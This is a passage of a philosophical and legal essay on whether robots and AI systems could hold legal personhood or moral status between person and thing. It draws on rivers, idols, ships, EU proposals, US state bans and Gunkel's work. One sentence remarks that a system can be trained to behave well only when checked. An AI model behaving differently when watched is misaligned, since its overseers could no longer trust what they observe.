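In other areas of law, a dog can still count as a thing. In a 2025 case that the Max Planck Institute mentions, a passenger's dog had escaped on the way to an Iberia plane. The European Court of Justice held that an animal counts as baggage under the Montreal Convention on air travel, which limits what an airline has to pay if the animal is lost.

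### Rivers and idols

The Whanganui River in New Zealand has far more rights than a dog has under German law. A 2017 Act made the river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. The Act settled a grievance that Māori along the river had pursued for well over a century. The government nominates one person to act for the river, and the tribes with interests in it nominate another. Te Awa Tupua owns the parts of the riverbed that the Crown used to own, though not the water, and has a fund of 30 million New Zealand dollars to support its health. Private landowners kept their land, and existing permits stayed in force, including those to divert water from the upper reaches to hydroelectric stations.

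The Whanganui River's representatives have to promote its health and well-being, which makes the river the best legal example of a lifeless thing with a standing of its own. But Goodpaster would say that clean water benefits the eels and the people rather than the river. The Act describes the river as a living whole because the Whanganui tribes see it that way. Someone who doesn't share their view can still support the Act as a matter of justice to them.

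In March 2017 an Indian court, the High Court of Uttarakhand, similarly declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state appealed, partly because it was unclear whether flood victims could now sue the rivers or the officials. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

Hindu idols have had legal personality in Indian courts for much longer, and with fewer difficulties. An idol can own land, sue and owe tax, while a human manager called a shebait looks after its affairs. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India, heard a dispute within the Mullick family of Calcutta. One member wanted to take the family idol to his own house when his turn came to worship it. The judges held that the idol's will about where it stayed deserved respect, and they wanted someone with no stake in the dispute to represent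 it.

In 2019, when the Supreme Court of India found for the deity Ram Lalla in the dispute over a holy site at Ayodhya, it said that the legal person is the religious purpose for which somebody gave the property. The idol embodies that purpose, and the gift survives even if the idol breaks. This explanation doesn't require the idol to be a moral patient. The arrangement protects donors and worshippers by stopping a manager from taking the temple's land. Worshippers may believe that it also protects a god, but the judges didn't have to decide that.

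### The ship as defendant

In American maritime law, a sailor whose employer hasn't paid him can sue the ship. A marshal arrests it in port, and it can't leave until the owner puts up security. If the sailor wins and nobody pays, the court sells the ship. This is useful because the ship is in port even when its owner is a company on the other side of the world.

American judges have sometimes treated a ship as the guilty party. In 1840 the captain of the brig *Malek Adhel* attacked several other vessels without the owners' knowledge. The US Supreme Court accepted that the owners were innocent but let the government keep the ship, and Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treats the vessel as the offender. English judges no longer describe ships this way. In the late 1990s the House of Lords held that the owners are the real defendants in a claim against a ship, though English claimants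 have continued to arrest ships as before.

How much legal standing something has is a poor guide to whether it matters morally. A ship can be a defendant, though it can't own anything or sue anybody. Its owner appears in court to defend it, and the procedure exists to benefit unpaid sailors, suppliers and people whose piers it has hit, rather than the ship. A dog in Germany can't be a party to a case, yet a law protects it for its own sake.

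### Electronic persons

The European Parliament considered a new status for robots that was closer to a ship's than to a dog's. The idea first appeared in the Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), which Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, prepared for the Legal Affairs Committee. Under the draft, the most sophisticated robots would have become electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". The full Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted the following February, mentioned only the obligation to make good any damage they caused.

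Even that was the last of six options that Parliament asked the European Commission to study, and it was for "the long run". The others included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund. Parliament worried about responsibility gaps but stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

An electronic person could pay damages only with money that somebody had given it, so the victim would be no better off than under the insurance scheme. If that money ran out and the owner's liability was limited, the victim would be worse off.

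In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that no existing model of legal personality would suit a robot. If a robot were a person in the way humans are, it would have human rights, such as a right to dignity. If it were modelled on a company, it would need people to direct it, and if it were modelled on a trust, it would need a human trustee.

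The first of these points is weak, because something can have some of the four parts of a right without the others. A ship, for example, can be liable for a collision without acquiring any dignity. The point about companies is much stronger. If there are always people behind the robot, the law can make them pay directly, and placing the robot between them and the law mainly helps them avoid liability. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had given the same warning in 2017.

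The Commission never proposed electronic persons. An expert group advised it in 2019 that they were unnecessary, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm, and in October 2020 Parliament changed its position and agreed. The European Union instead updated its rules on product liability. Under a 2024 directive, software counts as a product, so its maker must compensate people injured by a defect. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

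### Partial legal capacity

Some lawyers would give machines a limited legal status short of personhood. Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, has suggested reviving the peculium of Roman law. A robot that traded for its owner would have its own fund, and people who dealt with it could claim only against that fund. This might encourage people to use such robots, but it would shift risk from owners to everyone else. A firm could give a robot a fund of a hundred euros, and the robot could cause a million euros' worth of damage, so the law would need to set a minimum for the fund.

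The German lawyer Jan-Erik Schirmer builds on partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), a concept already in German law. An unborn child, for instance, can inherit but can't do most of what a legal person does. Schirmer would treat a software agent as a legal subject only so far as its role as a servant requires, for example when it concludes a contract for the company that uses it. An instrumentalist could accept this modest proposal.

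Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have a different reason for letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains their argument that a system with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so it would have something to lose by breaking the law. A ship, by contrast, can't respond to the threat of arrest. The system wouldn't have to be conscious, and the purpose would still be to protect people. The article acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change how an AI system behaves.

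In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run and that could hold assets and sign contracts without shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative for anything that requires a person's signature and, when it is set up, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. A Senate committee took up the bill again in August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) then reported that the government would change the rules on automated companies after criticism. The bill had not passed by late September, and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) feared that it would make the country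 a laboratory of artificial impunity.

All these proposals treat legal capacity as a convenience for people. In *Rights for Robots* (2020), the political scientist Joshua Gellers instead uses court cases about animals and rivers to ask when a robot might hold rights. His framework separates psychological personhood, which depends on mental capacities, from moral personhood and from legal personhood, which a legal system confers. An entity may qualify for one kind and not another. Gellers combines the framework with an environmental ethic that extends moral and legal consideration to nonhumans, and applies it to two imagined cases, one about animal-like companion robots and one about humanoid sex robots.

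The framework is useful because it rebuts the argument that a robot can't have legal rights simply because it isn't conscious. The Whanganui River has legal rights, and it isn't conscious in any ordinary sense either. But such precedents show only that a legislature can give rights to a robot. To show that it should, Gellers has to rely on his environmental ethic, and an ethic that includes rivers needn't include sex robots. People along the Whanganui had lived with the river for centuries and regarded it as an ancestor, and they asked Parliament to recognise that belief.

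### Laws against AI personhood

According to AI Frontiers, four American states had banned legal personhood for AI by September 2026: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to ban it since 2022.

The early laws had little to do with AI specifically. Idaho's ban on legal personhood also covers animals, environmental entities and inanimate objects, and Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, sees the Idaho and Utah statutes as reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and sentient machines. Three other states have bills that copy Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Washington's version lists AI alongside the weather and astronomical objects.

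Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, applies only to machines. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, summarises it as clarifying that a "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, software, hardware "or any type of machine". Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar ban by 94 votes to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill stalled in the Senate.

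The sponsors give two sorts of reason, one religious and one about blame. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told reporters that only humans bear the image of God. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, describes the bill as an attempt to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". This is a sensible aim, shared by critics of electronic persons, but a ban on personhood does little to achieve it because no American court now treats an AI system as a person. A company that wants to avoid blame can still say that nobody could have foreseen what its software would do, and answering that requires a rule about liability. The bans also don't apply to companies, so according to AI Frontiers, it might be possible to set up a corporation, which is a legal person, and let AI agents run it.

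Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, finds an inconsistency in how Idaho and Utah treat personhood. Both states tie it to human genetics, yet they also recognise corporations, which have no genes, as persons.

The Ohio bill goes further than the four enacted laws in one respect. According to Meeker's (2025) *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, AI systems would be "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. A legislature can decide who may own land because law creates ownership, but it cannot decide whether a machine can feel. The Regulatory Review accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but it objects that none of the bans has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged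 Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

The bans may settle less than either side thinks, because the law can protect a machine without treating it as a person. Utah bars its courts from treating an animal as a legal person, but it also punishes cruelty to animals. Tennessee could still pass the law Darling considered, against abusing companion robots, or require companies to keep old models running.

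### Whose purposes do they serve?

In law, these statuses do fall between person and thing, and some have been very stable. Courts have arrested ships for centuries without giving them the political rights of people. Anyone who claims that an intermediate status must become either full personhood or mere property has to explain why the legal status of ships has lasted.

Whether these legal statuses are also morally intermediate depends on whose interests they serve. Creditors can release an arrested ship whenever they like, because the procedure exists for them. An idol's legal status protects a donor's purpose. The law protects a dog for the dog's own sake, but it does so because dogs can suffer, and that reason doesn't extend to a machine that can't. People disagree about the river's moral status for the same reasons that they disagree about Goodpaster's argument.

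Suppose American law had made Jibo a legal person on the model of the Whanganui, with a guardian and a fund from the first $70 million. The guardian could have gone to court when SQN bought the servers, which no owner seems to have been able to do. But the guardian would have had to tell the judge whether it was best for Jibo to keep running as before, to move into NTT Disruption's "digital twin", or to stop. A dog's guardian could ask a vet what was good for the dog, but Jibo's guardian would have had to ask the owners what they wanted. A term in the sales contract could have protected their wishes without making the robot a person.

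## The charge that the middle position is unstable

A philosophical position is unstable if someone who accepts its reasons and thinks them through ends up with a different position. Gunkel made a complaint of this kind in 2016, writing that hybrid positions, like the two views they combine, "fail to provide a sustainable account" of social robots. Courts have kept ships between person and thing for centuries, but courts can enforce their own rules, and a philosophical position has to hold together without enforcement.

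Calling a hybrid position unstable could mean that it collapses into one of its neighbours, that it leaves too much undecided to guide anybody, or that it keeps mistaken assumptions from the views it combines. The third is Gunkel's main charge. A position can have one of these faults without the others.

### Does it collapse?

Critics have made the parts of the following argument separately, so this version is a reconstruction:

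1. Anything that counts morally does so either because of the interests of others or in its own right.
2. If a thing counts only because of the interests of others, instrumentalism can account for it with a few refinements.
3. If it counts in its own right, either some property separates the things that count from the things that don't, or everything counts.
4. If a property separates them, some machines may have it, and we are back to asking whether machines have rights.
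5. If everything counts, the view can't guide anyone, because every choice harms something.
6. So every hybrid position turns into instrumentalism, leads back to robot rights or becomes useless.

The second premise is mostly true. Müller's derived status depends on how the pencil's owner feels, and Brey's respect for flags depends on what flags mean to people. An instrumentalist would have to broaden the theory slightly, since the people who care about a flag may be neither its makers nor its users, but could keep everything important in it. But it is not clear why Brey should mind, because breaking a neighbour's heirloom is just as wrong whether we call the theory a hybrid or a refined instrumentalism.

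The fifth premise is too strong. Floridi thinks that everything counts morally, but he also thinks most things count for so little that throwing away a paper cup is not a hard decision.

The fourth premise is the weakest. It assumes that whatever makes a thing count in its own right is also the sort of property that could give it rights. James's humble person handles an ancient statue gently, for the statue's sake, because it has survived. That property distinguishes the statue from copies made last year, but it doesn't oblige anyone to ask whether the statue has rights. "Counts in its own right" can mean that a thing has a claim on us, or only that a good person may care about it apart from its usefulness. The argument works only for the first meaning.

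James's view therefore doesn't collapse, though partly because it requires so little. It justifies no more care for a robot than for a teapot with a similar history, which will disappoint anyone who was drawn to the ethics of things because robots seemed special.

Another reply is that rights are separable, as Hohfeld's analysis shows. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) gives the example of children, who have some rights but can't vote. A machine might then have only one claim, such as a claim against pointless destruction. But a machine with one claim has a right, so this is a small version of robot rights, not an alternative to it. The reply does show that the fourth premise is less alarming than it sounds, because being "back to" robot rights needn't mean letting machines vote.

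A better defense of a position just short of rights is that something could have moral status without the protection of a right. A right normally blocks certain trade-offs. For example, surgeons may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even to save somebody's life. Without that protection, a thing's discomfort would still count, but a large enough benefit to others could outweigh it. Many people think of mice this way, and they could think of a future machine this way too if it were capable of something like discomfort. This position is coherent, but it gives no moral status to a jug, or to Jibo unless Jibo could feel.

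Verbeek and Hanson face a similar dilemma about action. Either an artefact only contributes to what people do, which an instrumentalist can accept, or it is an agent that we could blame. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* proposes something in between. It argues that robots can't be responsible, because engineered products lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, but that people and artefacts acting together may form a collective agent that meets the conditions for responsibility.

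It isn't mysterious that a whole can do what its parts can't. A jury, for example, can convict a defendant, which no juror can do alone. It can do this because each juror can weigh evidence, and the chairs the jurors sit on don't help explain it. To keep the artefact in the collective agent, a defender would have to show that its role is more like a juror's than a chair's.

### Who decides?

Even if the middle position is stable, it may be too vague to use. A Pennsylvania law that took effect in 2020 classes self-driving delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Shimizu's review essay on Gunkel's work, *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* (2025). Suppose one of these robots meets a woman in a wheelchair on a pavement with room for only one of them. An instrumentalist sees a company's equipment in her way and can easily decide who should go first. Someone who gives the robot a little moral weight of its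 own has to say how much, and Introna can't, because he refuses to rank people and things.

Every moral theory leaves some conflicts open. Instrumentalism doesn't settle whether the woman should give way to a man with a pram, and if robots had rights, those rights would sometimes conflict too. Hard cases alone are therefore not enough to count against a hybrid position. Its particular difficulty is that it adds parties to the dispute without adding any way to find out what they need. The man with the pram can say that he is late for the doctor, but if the robot displays its route, we learn only what the delivery company wants.

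The charge matters more for some hybrid positions than for others. For Brey, the reasons to respect a thing come from people, whom we can ask, and animals, which we can observe. James gives things no claims, so there are none to conflict with anyone else's. The charge is most serious for Introna and Benso, who offer no rules for responding to the demands they think things make on us. They might answer that people also learn tact without rules. That seems fair when someone is deciding which old watch to keep, but a city has to settle in advance who gives way on its pavements and be able to explain the decision to the people who use them.

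Gunkel thinks that who gets to decide is a problem for the whole debate. As Shimizu explains, Gunkel adds this to the difficulties of defining what makes something a person and detecting it in a robot. Somebody has to make the decision, so the result may reflect who holds power. Women and slaves were once excluded because other people decided who counted as a person.

This is a good reason to distrust whoever draws the line, but it doesn't show that no line is more correct than another. The men who excluded women from political life had power, and they were also mistaken about women. If the line between persons and things were only a product of power, we couldn't call their view a mistake and could say only that the excluded had lost.

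### The assumptions that hybrids keep

Gunkel's *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) completes a trilogy that began with *The Machine Question* (2012) and continued with *Robot Rights* (2018). He spends a chapter on proposals to treat robots as both person and thing. The obvious precedent is the Roman slave, and Gunkel calls the proposals "Slavery 2.0".

Gunkel objects that if an autonomous robot committed a crime, it would be very hard to divide the responsibility between the "slave" and its master. He also objects to reviving a concept with slavery's history, and thinks exporting it would impose one culture's categories on societies that already include animals, rivers and tools in their moral and social networks. Smith's (2023) review of the book, also titled *Person, Thing, Robot*, quotes his warning that this risks "reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism".

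These are strong objections to modelling robots on slaves, but they matter much less for a hybrid position modelled on a ship or a protected animal. Gunkel also objects to hybrids more generally. In 2016 he said that he did not want to end the debate by "brokering a deal between competing factions", because all the factions share assumptions that he rejects. One is that the world divides into those who count and things that do not. Another is that we have to find out which of these something is before we can know how to treat it. A hybrid position adds a third category between the two but otherwise keeps these assumptions.

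Gunkel's charge fits the proposals for partial legal capacity quite well, but it doesn't fit the two hybrids he named in 2016, actor-network theory and the ethics of things. Latour refuses to give people and objects fixed characters before they meet, and Introna objected to the court's test for Data because it required the court to decide first what Data was. Whatever is wrong with their views, they were trying to drop the same assumptions as Gunkel.

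A position also doesn't fail just because it uses two existing categories. "Greenish blue" depends on both green and blue, yet it can describe a color accurately. Gunkel needs to show that the categories themselves are flawed, and by Shimizu's account he gives three reasons.

One objection to the categories of person and thing is that they are too rigid, as the exclusion of women, slaves and animals from personhood shows. But people who opposed slavery often argued that slaves were persons, which kept the category and corrected how it was applied.

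Gunkel also says that the debate about robots is deadlocked, and compares it with the dispute between rationalists and empiricists before Kant. Some disputes last because both sides share a mistake, but others last because the question is hard or because there isn't enough evidence yet, and researchers haven't had very long to study social robots.

Finally, Gunkel argues that the division between persons and things is a Western one. Speakers of Cree distinguish the animate from the inanimate without ranking one above the other, and regard both as kin. In the African tradition of Ubuntu, someone becomes a person through relations with other people. These examples show that people can live without the Western division. They are less helpful with robots, because a community that grants personhood through relationships still has to decide whether a relationship with a robot confers it.

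### The encounter comes first

Gunkel proposes reversing the usual assumption that what something is determines how we should treat it. Following Levinas, for whom ethics comes before any theory of what exists, he thinks that we first respond to whatever we meet, and that our response determines what it is for us. In a phrase Shimizu quotes, the relationship "comes first and takes precedence over the individual relata" (the individuals it connects).

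People often thank Siri and Alexa without considering whether a voice assistant can appreciate it. If asked why, they may mention a property of the device, such as its friendly voice. Gunkel thinks people usually cite properties in moral judgement this way, to justify treatment that a relationship has already produced. He capitalises "Thing" when he means a thing that people no longer regard as an object to master. The robot is a good place to begin because it fits neither of the old categories, but he means his argument to apply to animals and the environment too.

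Shimizu reports Gunkel's replies to several objections. Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas object that if relationships determine moral status, anything goes. Gunkel accepts the word "relativism" but denies that anything goes. He takes relativism to mean that people are always making and revising their standards, and he welcomes the philosopher Charles Ess's idea of an ethical pluralism between absolutism and "anything goes".

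Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that if the way humans treat a thing determines whether it counts morally, humans are still at the centre of ethics. Gunkel replies that ethics is a human problem and that nobody can do it from a non-human standpoint. This is reasonable, but many instrumentalists would give the same reply if accused of being human-centred.

Sætra's other objection is that our relationships with things depend on what they are like, so their properties matter. Gunkel concedes this and insists only that properties come in later. But the order in which we think of something doesn't tell us what makes it true. A mathematician may be sure of a conjecture for years without a proof, and will still give it up if someone finds a counterexample. Similarly, I may respond to a robot's cry before asking whether it feels anything, and the answer may still show that my response was a mistake.

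Shimizu suggests that Gunkel is mainly describing how moral judgements arise rather than prescribing how we should make them. This would answer the charge of relativism, because describing how people judge does not endorse their judgements. But it is hard to talk about moral status in purely descriptive terms, because saying that something has moral status implies that people should take it into account.

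To avoid the confusion, Shimizu proposes separating two kinds of demand. Moral status makes a demand on everyone, while a relationship can make a demand on just one person, who has found that a particular robot matters to them. A sailor may feel bound to an old boat in this way without expecting anyone else to care about it. The proposal is attractive because it gives Kenneth Williams a reason to look after his Jibo without implying that SQN had the same reason. It also leaves the property-based account of moral status almost unchanged, more or less as Shimizu intends.

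Shimizu then raises a case that the proposal doesn't settle. Someone wants to save a familiar robot instead of a stranger, but believes that only the stranger is conscious. Gunkel might say that wanting to save the robot isn't wrong, because this is how our ethics starts. The rescuer still has to choose. If the stranger should come first because she is conscious, then a property matters more than the relationship, and if the robot should come first, then Gunkel's critics were right to worry.

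### Does Gunkel escape his own charges?

Reviewers have admired the book's survey of the debate more than its conclusion. The publisher quotes Gogoshin, Mäkelä and Hakli (2023), in *Review Essay*, as "confident that it will be a staple among robophilosophers". Smith calls the last chapter "not a solution" so much as a way of clearing old habits of thought, and approves of it on those terms. Others found the chapter much less developed than the six before it. They pointed out that the book argues against sorting everything into two groups but sorts everyone in the debate into critics and advocates, and that it says very little about what a relationship is.

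That omission matters because the collapse argument applies to Gunkel too. If everything we encounter can call for a response, everything counts, and he has the same difficulty as Introna. If only some relationships give a thing standing, those relationships separate the things that count from the things that don't, and we need to know which ones they are. Someone who treats robots as mere tools also has a relationship with them, and could say that it settles what they are.

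Gunkel also doesn't explain whose response to a robot should prevail when one person thanks it and another kicks it. He ends by asking who "we" are, and Shimizu stresses that Gunkel offers the book as an invitation to a discussion, not its conclusion. An invitation doesn't have to settle cases, but then it is unfair to reject hybrid positions for failing to settle them.

He does better on the charge of keeping old assumptions, because he tries to give up the idea that we must classify a thing before responding to it. But without that idea, he can't easily explain how a response could be wrong.

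Toivakainen (2016), in *Machines and the face of ethics*, criticises both Gunkel and Introna from within Levinas's ethics. Toivakainen argues that our ethical relationship with people and living animals is pervasive, that artefacts are tied to us in a different way, and that wanting to give them an ethical face suggests "a fantasy to avoid ethical responsibility". This is too harsh if applied to everyone who has felt they owed something to a robot, and an argument can be sound even if the person making it has bad motives. But the criticism has some merit, because it is much easier to be good to a robot, which rarely needs anything inconvenient and can be put away, than to a difficult neighbour.

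### Attention owed to people

Many critics are less concerned with whether the middle position is coherent than with whether it deserves attention. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) call debates in robot ethics "First World philosophical musings" at best. They would rather discuss biased machines, the exploitation of workers and the loss of privacy, which harm the least privileged people most. The complaint predates current technology. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) reports that Pakistani colleagues mocked Sohail Inayatullah, who co-wrote an essay on robot rights in 1988, for worrying about robots when they had no human rights themselves.

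Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, tried to measure the problem in a paper from April. They describe a "blind spot" in which concern for hypothetical future machines pushes documented harm to people into the background. Their examples of that harm include COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk disproportionately often, and a recruiting program that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges. They then compared the research on the moral status of machines with the research on reducing bias:

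| | Moral status and robot rights | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |

The two fields have similar numbers of publications, but research on bias has about three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents per publication. Karthikeyan and Boudourides see a mismatch between what scholars write about and what institutions act on.

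The figures seem to me better news for their side than they allow.

Funders and policymakers already favour the work on bias by a wide margin. If concern for robots were crowding out concern for people, we would expect the reverse. Karthikeyan and Boudourides deny that attention to one subject must reduce attention to the other, and they accept that the philosophical questions are legitimate. The remaining charge is that nearly ten thousand publications may be too many for machines that might never exist.

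That is a fair question to put to philosophers and their employers, but it doesn't show that any hybrid position is false. A position may be right even if it is raised when other problems are more urgent.

Defenders can add that part of the ethics of things is about harm to people. Amazon's recruiting program is a good example of mediation, because it changed which applicants a recruiter noticed, whatever the recruiter thought about women. Illies and Meijers would hold its designers responsible for the options it gave recruiters. Birhane and van Dijk also describe a more political defence, that discussing robot rights exposes the Western and paternalistic foundations of ethics and so helps people whom those foundations have excluded. Such discussion may help them, but much less directly than fixing the recruiting program would.

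The human-centred objection is strongest against Introna, who asks for attention to every bolt and cup. Attention is limited, and he cannot justify giving more of it to the rejected applicants than to objects.

### Persons who feel nothing

Pressure also comes from the other side. Many people who take a middle position on robots assume that a machine without feelings can't be a candidate for full rights, and look for some lesser standing to give it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, published in July, deny the assumption. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that two "moral powers" make someone a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting on them. The other is a capacity for a conception of the good, which involves forming,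 revising and pursuing an idea of what is worth doing. Their argument runs:

1. Anyone who has both moral powers is a person for the purposes of justice.
2. Neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.
3. An AI system could in principle have both powers without being sentient.
4. Such a system would be a person, with claims of its own.

They don't think any current system qualifies. The powers have to be stable and last over time, and they doubt that today's language models have them, even with added software that lets the models plan, remember and use tools. They also don't expect the powers to appear by themselves in later models. Developers would probably have to design for them.

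Rawls wanted an account of the person that citizens could share while disagreeing about the mind or the soul. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that requiring sentience would reintroduce those disagreements. They also doubt that sentience secures very much, noting that everyone agrees pigs are sentient but "it doesn't do them much good."

An obvious objection is that nothing could matter to a being that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we would seriously wrong persons by treating them as merely sentient, since people owe one another much more than the prevention of pain. This is true of human beings. A woman whose brother secretly reads her diary has been wronged even if she never finds out. But she would mind if she knew, and the difficult question is whether a machine could mind anything without feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could say that a being minds in the sense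 justice requires if it has aims and can judge whether others treat those aims fairly. A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its dock doesn't qualify, because it can't consider whether cleaning the carpet is worthwhile.

Their account avoids the need to detect consciousness, but it still requires detecting a sense of justice. A system might write well about fairness without having one. Its conduct over a long period would be some evidence, as it is with people, though developers can train a system to behave well when someone is checking.

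Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to the possibility of artificial persons. Philosophers could add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's account, or abandon it. Societies could give artificial persons the same rights as human beings, or accept them as persons but work out afresh what the two kinds of person would owe each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the last response, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they would cooperate. For example, a system that could resume exactly where it left off might have no complaint about being off overnight, but a strong one about being copied without permission.

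This is not a hybrid position, since such systems would be full persons. But it gives defenders of the middle position some of what they wanted, because it allows what we owe a being to vary with the kind of being it is. It also makes the collapse argument's fourth premise less threatening, since hybrid theorists have less reason to fear asking whether machines have rights if the answer can be this specific.
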